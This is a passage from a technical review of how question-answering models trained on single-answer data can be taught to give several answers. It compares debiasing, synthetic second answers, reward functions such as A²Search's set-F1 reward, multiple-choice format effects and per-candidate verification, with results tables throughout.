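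Restoring some counterexamples helped far more. With 20% restored, the models recovered about half of the lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, those examples would make up only about 5% of the new training set. Further gains came slowly, and even with 70% restored, accuracy was below that of full training.

Leaving out multi-answer questions is a more extreme case, because a model trained on single-answer data never sees a list of two answers as correct for any question. In Reif and Schwartz's training sets, every label still appeared, but not in every kind of example. A model trained on their question pairs, for instance, still saw both "duplicate" and "not duplicate" as correct answers.

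### Training on answers in one position

Experiments on answer position are more relevant because they use question answering and can remove the counterexamples to a known cue. They also had better results.

Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples among 5,000 training questions from the Stanford dataset. With no counterexamples, BERT did much better on questions where the cue worked than on questions where it failed, for all three cues they tested. For answer position, the gap disappeared when about 70% of the questions were counterexamples. The full Stanford dataset has a similar share, which fits the earlier finding that BERT has no position gap after training on all of it. For word overlap and answer type, a gap remained at almost every proportion. Those two gaps may not be entirely due to the cues, since the right date is harder to find in a passage with several dates.

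Ko and colleagues tested whether debiasing works without counterexamples. They trained BERT only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, with a bias model based only on which words were in that sentence. The table gives F1 on the full development set of each dataset. The last column is for models trained on more data, with answers in all positions.

| Dataset | No debiasing | Product of experts | Learned mixin | All positions |
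|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford dataset | 37.5 | 42.2 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Natural Questions | 56.8 | 56.8 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| NewsQA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 44.5 | 69.9 |

On the Stanford dataset, the learned mixin recovered most of the F1 lost by training on the biased set. It scored only 3.4 points below the 85.1 F1 achieved by training on a random sample of the same size. It recovered less on Natural Questions and much less on NewsQA.

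The product of experts probably did badly because its bias model was too weak. Ko and colleagues gave each word in the first sentence a log score of 1 and every other word 0, which makes a word in the first sentence only about 2.7 times as likely to be the answer. In a passage with five equally long sentences, the first would get about 40% of the bias model's probability. The learned mixin multiplied the scores by 7.42 on average, which would raise the first sentence's share to over 99%. With a bias model that confident, learning to prefer the first sentence would have barely reduced the main model's training loss.

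Simpler changes worked about as well. When Ko and colleagues deleted everything after the first sentence from the training passages, BERT's F1 on the Stanford dataset rose from 37.5 to 81.2. Shuffling the sentences instead raised it to 81.9. Shuffling creates counterexamples because the answer can then be in any sentence. Deletion doesn't create any, but it keeps the model from learning that the later sentences never contain the answer.

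Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, developed the second idea further. Their system answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites each sentence of the passage so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "the game" becomes "Super Bowl 50".
2. A reader, trained only on first sentences, looks for an answer in each sentence separately.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest probability.

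At first, the reader had never seen a sentence without an answer, so it was often confident about wrong ones. Tran and Kretchmar therefore added questions paired with similar first sentences from other passages, and trained the reader to return nothing for them. These are the average F1 scores for six models:

| Training | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers, full passages | 91.1 | 22.9 |
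| Single sentences | 65.2 | 50.8 |
| Single sentences, with unanswerable questions | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Same number of questions, answers in any position | 90.3 | 89.8 |

The final system gained about 50 points on answers outside the first sentence, but it lost 10 points on answers in the first sentence and still scored well below a normally trained one. Some errors occur because it reads each sentence separately. For example, one question is about the cost of the stadium that hosted Super Bowl 50, but the sentence with the price doesn't mention the game.

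### Why the number of answers is harder to repair

A model trained only on questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage still learns most of what it needs to find answers elsewhere. To find a date or a name in the first sentence, it has to match the question to the content of the passage, and it can do the same in later sentences. Debiasing only has to stop it from ignoring those sentences.

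Single-answer data also teaches a model to match questions to passages. But a model that no longer stops automatically after "English" still has to classify "French" as correct or incorrect. In its training data, everything after the first answer was wrong, so it has no examples of when to continue. Removing its preference for stopping could just as easily make it list too many answers.

Tran and Kretchmar's results suggest that this kind of decision needs its own training examples. Their reader model could already find an answer in a sentence, but its F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose by more than 22 points when they also trained it to return nothing for sentences without an answer. They could make those no-answer examples automatically because an unrelated sentence usually doesn't answer the question. Examples with a second correct answer are harder to make automatically because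 a person or a program has to find that answer first.

A model trained on single answers may still be able to give several, because the argument applies only to what the fine-tuning data can teach. Pretraining text contains many lists, a prompt can ask for every answer, and some systems, such as Amouyal and colleagues' separate reader, check each passage or candidate individually and collect the results.

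Some evidence suggests that pretraining can make up for gaps in biased training data. When Shinoda and colleagues compared how readily models learn the three cues, RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions that none of the cues solved, probably because of its extra pretraining. Yang and colleagues found that image models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets did consistently better on the groups where they performed worst.

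Pretraining complicates any test of debiasing on single-answer data. If the debiased model returned complete lists, it might have kept an ability from pretraining that ordinary fine-tuning weakens. To tell whether debiasing added anything, a researcher would have to test the pretrained model on the same multi-answer questions before fine-tuning.

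## Adding second answers to the training data and the reward

The obvious remedy for a training set that has no questions with several correct answers is to add some. Researchers have done this by inventing second answers and by searching for real ones that annotators missed. Others have changed the reward so that a model scores higher when it gives more than one answer. Models trained in these ways usually give more wrong answers or become less accurate on questions that have only one correct answer.

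### Invented second answers

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, treated the single-answer assumption as a cue that makes models easy to mislead. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a relative of BERT pretrained to predict whole spans) on the extended Stanford dataset, where every question has one answer or none. They gave about 20% of the answerable questions a second answer, in three steps:

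1. They paired each question with ten other passages and had ten trained models look for an answer there. The most frequent prediction became the second answer, provided it shared few words with the gold answer.
2. ChatGPT turned the question and the second answer into a statement.
3. A program inserted the statement at a random point between sentences of the original passage.

For example, one question is about which General Assembly resolution established genocide as a prosecutable act in 1948. The gold answer is the Genocide Convention, and the inserted sentence gives "Resolution 46/3" instead. That answer is false, but the passage now supports it, which is all an extractive model needs. To check that the models hadn't memorized the false answers, Tran and Kretchmar replaced each inserted sentence with the false answer alone, so that nothing in the passage supported it. RoBERTa's F1 was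 78.4 on these passages and 78.8 on the originals.

They also changed the loss. The standard loss treats an unanswerable question as if its answer were a special token at the start of the input. The new one has two parts. The first is the usual softmax loss, except that an unanswerable question spreads its target evenly over all *n* tokens. The second judges each token separately. If *s*ₖ is the start score of token *k*, σ is the function that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1, and *y*ₖ is 1 where a gold answer starts and 0 elsewhere, then:

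tagging loss = −Σₖ [*y*ₖ log σ(*s*ₖ) + (1 − *y*ₖ) log(1 − σ(*s*ₖ))]

End scores have the same loss, and the total loss is twice the softmax part plus the tagging part. The model returns its highest-scoring span, or nothing if that span's score is negative. On an unanswerable question with 384 tokens, the softmax part can push a token's score up with a gradient of at most 2/384 (about 0.005), while the tagging part pushes any score above zero down with a gradient of at least 0.5. Scores therefore tend to end up negative, as they should.

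With two gold answers, the softmax part of the loss is lowest when each answer has a probability of 0.5, so training no longer pushes the second answer's probability towards zero. The tagging part allows both answers to have probabilities near 1.

### Attacks with a misleading sentence

Tran and Kretchmar tested the models with two attacks that each add a sentence to the passage. In one example, the question asks for the body of water to the east, and the answer is the Colorado River. The first attack, an automatic version of Jia and Liang's, adds that "Sea" is the name of the body of water to the west. The second says "not east" instead of "west". The table gives F1 on answerable questions, averaged over the three models.

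| Training | No attack | Changed words | Added "not" | Average loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 | 40.7 |
| New loss only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 13.2 |

The new loss function alone gives no protection, so the improvement comes from the second answers. Together, the two changes lower the score on ordinary answerable questions by 4.9 points, and the loss function accounts for about half of that drop. F1 on the dataset's unanswerable questions rose from 76.1 to 81.1, which offsets the drop if both kinds of question count equally.

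Standard models do so badly on the second attack because they tend to return no answer when a sentence contradicts the question. This is reasonable in this dataset, where unanswerable questions closely resemble the passage. If a question can have at most one answer, a single sentence that nearly matches the question but contradicts it can seem like enough evidence that the question has no answer. Training on questions that two sentences answer should make a model more likely to assess each sentence separately.

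A simpler explanation, though, is that the models may just have become used to passages containing sentences like those in the attack. The sentences inserted in training, like the attack sentences, combine the wording of the question with a new answer. Training on the same insertions with only the original answer marked as correct would separate the two explanations, but Tran and Kretchmar don't report doing this.

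They report a cleaner test of the second answers on the original Stanford dataset, which has no unanswerable questions. Without the tagging loss, the second answers are the only change there. The drop under the first attack shrank from 23.8 points to 16.5, and F1 without an attack fell by only 0.2. On the extended dataset, the drop under the same attack had shrunk from 27.9 to 9.9. So the second answers help on both datasets, but much of the larger gain seems to come from keeping models from wrongly abstaining.

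The new loss also helps with questions that the passage doesn't answer. On AGent, a set of such questions, it raised F1 from 47.3 to 61.7, and adding second answers raised F1 to 65.7. The paper's table therefore shows a gain of 14.4 points from the loss alone. The paper's text gives this gain as 18.4 points, which is the gain from both changes together.

None of these models returned two answers. The test questions had one answer each, and the program still output only the highest-scoring span. The results are good evidence that attackers can exploit what models learn from single-answer data, but they don't show that training on second answers teaches a model to list several answers. Because the tagging loss scores each token separately, the program could easily have returned every span with a positive score and been tested on MultiSpanQA.

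### Finding answers that annotators missed

In *A²SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for real second answers to 49,938 questions from Natural Questions, MuSiQue and 2Wiki. Questions in the last two datasets require several facts.

1. Five language models with a Wikipedia search tool answered each question 16 times, which produced about four million attempts.
2. A filter removed attempts that matched the gold answer, as well as duplicates. It also removed all of a model's attempts at a question if none of them had reached the gold answer.
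3. Four other models judged whether the search results in each attempt supported its answer. An answer needed the approval of at least three, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 that passed.
4. A language model merged different names for the same answer.

The automatic search found at least one further answer for 19.0% of the questions. The share was 27.6% for MuSiQue, 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2Wiki. Min and colleagues' annotators found several answers for nearly half of their training questions, which also came from Natural Questions. They were looking for every possible reading, so the figures measure slightly different things, but the automatic search probably misses many answers because it can find only those the five models generate. Those models had been trained on single-answer data, so that training had not removed every alternative.

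Some of the alternatives aren't distinct answers. In one example, the gold answer for a place of death is Constantinople and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Other alternatives are clearly distinct, such as the owners of two record labels that released the same singer's work.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on set F1 (which they call AnsF1):

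reward = 0 if the output has the wrong format

reward = 0.1 if the format is right but no answer matches

reward = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − set F1) otherwise

This means that adding a wrong guess to a right answer lowers the reward fairly little. Suppose a question has one gold answer, and a model's first candidate is right with a probability of 0.6 and its second with a probability of 0.2. Giving only the first earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 on average. One right answer and one wrong one have a set F1 of 0.67 and earn 0.87, so giving both candidates earns 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.71 on average. If the reward were only set F1, giving both would earn 0.53 and giving one 0.60. So a model trained this way may list two answers because either might be right, even when there is no evidence that both are.

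The most useful control is SinSearch, which was trained on the same questions with only the original gold answers. AbgSearch was trained on AmbigQA instead. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter versions, and a larger model from earlier work, on AmbigQA and four datasets whose questions require several facts.

| Model | Four datasets, set F1 | Four datasets, recall | AmbigQA, set F1 | AmbigQA, recall |
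|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinSearch | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 38.4 |
| SinSearch, three attempts | 46.0 | 49.8 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
| AbgSearch | 31.1 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 43.9 |
| ReSearch-32B | 46.2 | 46.2 | 44.1 | 38.2 |
| A²Search | 48.4 | 51.2 | 48.1 | 43.2 |

A²Search reaches a set F1 of 48.4, against 46.2 for ReSearch-32B, a model more than four times its size. But A²Search gave 1.51 answers per question on average and the four datasets record only one, so its lead mostly shows that giving an extra candidate raises set F1. When ReSearch-32B also had three attempts, its set F1 was 48.8 and its recall 54.9, both slightly higher than A²Search's. Some of the extra answers are also better than their scores reflect, because the same verification method found unrecorded answers for 8% to 20% of the questions in these test sets.

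AmbigQA is the only test set here with several gold answers per question. A²Search was not trained on AmbigQA, but its recall there was 4.8 points higher than SinSearch's and its set F1 was 3.5 points higher. Giving SinSearch three attempts barely raised its recall, as one would expect if the single-answer reward had concentrated its output on one answer. In the smaller models, however, three attempts were enough for SinSearch to match A²Search's recall.

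This comes close to the ideal experiment, which would change only the gold answers. But SinSearch also had a different prompt and gave only one answer per attempt, so the output format changed too. The results also don't separate questions with one gold answer from those with several, and many of AmbigQA's extra answers belong to other readings of the question.

### A reward for a fixed number of answers

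Another approach is to require several answers every time. Puri and colleagues had a model write *K* different answers in one response and gave it one point for each that was in the gold set:

reward = number of the *K* answers that are correct

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with *K* = 3 on 25,000 examples from DDXPlus, a medical dataset that lists several plausible diagnoses for a patient's symptoms. They trained the single-answer version with the standard reward and tested it both by sampling three separate responses and by asking for three answers at once.

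| Training | How it gave three answers | Correct answers per set | First answer correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One response | 0.31 | 24% | 1,131 |
| Single-answer | Three responses | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Single-answer | One response | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Multi-answer | One response | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

The third row is the control, in which the single-answer model was asked for three diagnoses. This raised the number of correct diagnoses slightly, and multi-answer training added another 0.12. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that single-answer training gives better accuracy when only one answer counts, 50% against 42%. But the single-answer model also fell to 42% when it had to give three diagnoses at once, so the loss seems to come from the three-answer format rather than the multi-answer reward, at least in this comparison.

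The reward has no penalty for wrong answers, since the model must always give three. Each set averaged 0.79 correct answers, so only about 26% of the diagnoses were right. This training can't teach a model when to stop, because the prompt fixes the number of answers, *K*. Raising *K* from two to five steadily increased the number of correct diagnoses, but someone still has to choose it.

The method doesn't need multi-answer questions. Puri and colleagues also trained on HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed, so that the model often had to guess. Each question had one gold answer, and the model earned its point if any of its three guesses matched. The gold answer was among the guesses 27% of the time, compared with 23% when the single-answer model had to give three guesses and 17% when it responded three times. The first guess was about as accurate as before.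 Giving three guesses is useful for expressing doubt about a single fact, but at least two of them are always wrong.

In a second version of the reward, the model states a confidence level with each answer, and the reward falls by the average squared error of those levels. In principle, a user could then discard the doubtful answers and keep a list of the right length. For the first answer, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.01 on the medical questions but 0.31 on HotpotQA, where a single-answer model trained in the same way had a gap of 0.13. The model tended to make its three confidence levels add up to 1, as if one of its three answers had to be right, though usually none was.

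### A reward that depends on the question

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, let the model choose how many answers to give, up to about five. The model also writes the interpretation of the question that leads to each answer. The reward is recall if the training question has several gold answers and precision if it has one. Before scoring, a program pairs the model's answers with the gold answers one-to-one, so repeated answers don't increase the reward.

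The table compares this with the other rewards, supposing that every match is exact.

| Gold answers | Model's answers | A²Search | Fixed *K* = 3 | Recall or precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | English | 0.87 | – | 0.50 |
| English, French | English, French | 1 | – | 1 |
| English, French | English, French, German | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris | Paris | 1 | – | 1 |
| Paris | Paris, Lyon | 0.87 | – | 0.50 |
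| Paris | Paris, Lyon, Nice | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 |

Leaving out French lowers the recall reward much more than it lowers A²Search's reward. But adding German doesn't lower the recall reward at all, so only the questions with one gold answer discourage long lists.

Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks. Abg-CoQA consists of questions in a conversation about a passage, and 741 of its 6,468 training questions are ambiguous. Ambrosia asks for database queries, and 1,026 of its 3,406 training requests are ambiguous. For example, in a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. They repeated the ambiguous examples until these outnumbered the others three to one, so in Abg-CoQA the model saw each ambiguous example about 23 times as often as each clear one. The same kind of reweighting fails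 on pure single-answer data, but it is possible here because the training data includes ambiguous examples to repeat.

These results compare the same model with prompting alone, with supervised fine-tuning on the gold answers, and with the new reward. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every gold answer.

| Task and training | Ambiguous, recall | Ambiguous, precision | Full coverage | Clear, recall | Clear, precision |
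|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, prompt only | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 77.7 | 40.6 |
| Conversation, fine-tuned | 48.1 | 70.3 | 20.3 | 77.6 | 70.6 |
| Conversation, new reward | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 90.9 | 40.7 |
| Databases, prompt only | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Databases, fine-tuned | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Databases, new reward | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |

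On conversations, the model's precision on clear questions was only 40.7%, 30 points below the fine-tuned model's. Its recall was 90.9%, so it gave roughly two answers per clear question. The oversampling may be partly responsible. If a model always gets its answers right but can't tell whether a question has one gold answer or two, and 75% of the training questions have two, its average reward is 0.88 for always giving two answers and 0.63 for always giving one. In the original proportions, always giving one would be better, with an average reward of 0.94 against 0.56. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are preferable to silently choosing the wrong one when safety matters. That is reasonable, but most questions in the original dataset are clear.

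The new reward did not have this drawback on database queries. A program can run each query and compare the results, so the training signal is more accurate than the word overlap used for conversations.

Fine-tuning on complete answer sets lowered full coverage on conversations from 45.5% to 20.3%, even after rebalancing, so supplying second answers is not always enough. However, the fine-tuned model didn't write out any reasoning or interpretations for this task, so it differed from the model trained with the new reward in more than its training objective. On AmbiQT, a separate set of database questions that neither model had trained on, full coverage was 9.1% for the fine-tuned model and 49.1% for the model trained with the new reward. This suggests that the latter learned something about ambiguity beyond the patterns of one dataset. Like SinSearch's results, though, these mostly concern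 questions with several readings, and the main comparisons don't include a model trained with the same method on one answer per question.

### Training with different numbers of options

Multiple-choice training gives some indirect evidence of how closely models adapt to the format of their training data. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly removed wrong options from 9,417 ten-option questions to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. Every question still had exactly one correct option. They trained two models on each version, including the original, by reinforcement learning and tested them on all five.

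| Training questions | Llama 3.1 8B, two options | Llama 3.1 8B, ten options | Qwen2 7B, two options | Qwen2 7B, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Ten options | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |
| Equal mix of all five | 80.0 | 57.6 | 71.3 | 49.0 |

Models generally did best when trained and tested on the same or nearly the same number of options. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on ten-option questions rose from 62.6% to 62.9% after training on two options, and to 67.9% after training on ten.

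The option letters are probably part of the reason. After training on two options, the models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the correct answers were spread evenly over all ten letters. The letters C to J had never been correct in training, much as a second answer never appears in single-answer data.

Training Llama on a mix of formats, with 20% of the questions in each, gave an average accuracy of 66.0% across the five tests, compared with 66.1% for the best single format and an average of 65.3% over the single formats. For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 58.8%, 59.2% and 58.6%. With 1,413 test questions, differences this small could be noise. Mixing formats therefore works about as well as choosing the best one, which helps when nobody knows the test format in advance.

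Guo and colleagues also had each model invent eight more wrong options for the two-option questions. Training on these expanded questions raised accuracy on ten-option tests from 52.4% to 56.1% for Llama and from 46.7% to 50.7% for Qwen. Invented material can thus make up for a format the training data lacks, as it did for Tran and Kretchmar. But a wrong option is much easier to invent than a correct second answer, and a model trained on any of these versions still learns that one option is enough.

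### Checking each candidate separately

A system can also avoid the decision to stop. It collects every plausible candidate and then asks a separate yes-or-no question about each, so that accepting "English" doesn't count against "French". *RoMQA*'s closed setting works this way with a given list of candidates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, built a system called RI²VER that finds the candidates itself:

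1. It retrieves 1,000 passages, and a language model reads the top 200 one at a time and lists every possible answer in each.
2. A language model splits the question into simpler checks. For a question about who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School, it asks whether the candidate is a person, whether they worked at Curtis and whether they worked at Juilliard.
3. For each factual check, the system retrieves one more passage about the candidate.
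4. It keeps a candidate only if the model considers "True" more probable than "False" on every check.

The table compares this with reading all 200 passages in one prompt and with reading them separately without the checks. The readers are Llama 3.1 models, and the smaller one does the checking in both cases.

| Reader and method | QAMPARI precision | QAMPARI recall | QAMPARI F1 | RoMQA precision | RoMQA recall | RoMQA F1 |
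|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one prompt | 26.6 | 37.8 | 28.1 | 14.3 | 18.3 | 10.7 |
| 8B, separate | 10.2 | 69.5 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| 8B, separate with checks | 31.4 | 60.2 | 36.3 | 15.4 | 32.1 | 15.8 |
| 70B, one prompt | 32.8 | 37.2 | 33.6 | 21.3 | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| 70B, separate | 27.8 | 66.5 | 35.4 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 14.4 |
| 70B, separate with checks | 37.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 | 19.6 | 31.5 | 19.2 |

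Separate reading finds far more of the answers, including nearly all of those in the retrieved passages on QAMPARI, but it also collects many wrong ones. For a QAMPARI question with 13 answers, the 8B reader would list about nine correct answers and 79 wrong ones if it scored exactly at its average. The checks would leave about eight correct and 17 wrong.

Each check can also reject a correct answer, and the errors add up. If a model judges each of three true statements correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a correct answer passes all three checks 86% of the time. The 8B system keeps about that share of its recall on QAMPARI, but only 73% on RoMQA, where questions often combine more conditions.

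How much separate checking helps also depends on the reader. With the small fine-tuned models from Amouyal and colleagues' study, the checks raised F1 on QAMPARI from 16.7 to 24.9 for the reader that processes passages separately. Fusion-in-Decoder, which processes the passages together and writes one list, reached 30.2. Xu and colleagues' method of choosing options one after another also had a higher exact match score than asking separate yes-or-no questions. Separate checking works best when a reader misses many answers in a long text and a reliable check is available. It also takes a lot of computation, because the reader runs 200 times per question before any checking begins.

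### How much multi-answer data the methods used

The amount of multi-answer training data varies widely, and some methods used none.

| Method | Training questions with several answers |
|---|---|
| Tran and Kretchmar's second answers | About 20% of the answerable questions |
| A²Search | 19.0% |
| Fixed number of answers, medical | Share not reported |
| Fixed number of answers, HotpotQA | None |
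| Recall or precision, conversation | 11.5%, repeated to make up 75% |
| Recall or precision, databases | 30.1%, repeated to make up 75% |
| RI²VER with Llama readers | None, since it involves no further training |

Only A²Search and the models from Saparina and Lapata have to learn from examples how many answers to give, and the training data for both included some questions with several answers. The fixed-number method sets the number in the prompt, RI²VER determines it through a series of yes-or-no checks, and Tran and Kretchmar's models return at most one span.

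None of these comparisons varies the share of multi-answer questions while keeping the rest of the training the same, so they don't show how small a share would be enough. Reif and Schwartz's models improved a lot with a small share of counterexamples, but those were classification tasks with familiar labels. For lists of answers, the right share probably also depends on how easily a model can distinguish multi-answer questions from single-answer ones. When the wording and the passage give little indication of which kind a question is, more multi-answer examples will improve recall but lower precision, as they seem to have done on Abg-CoQA.
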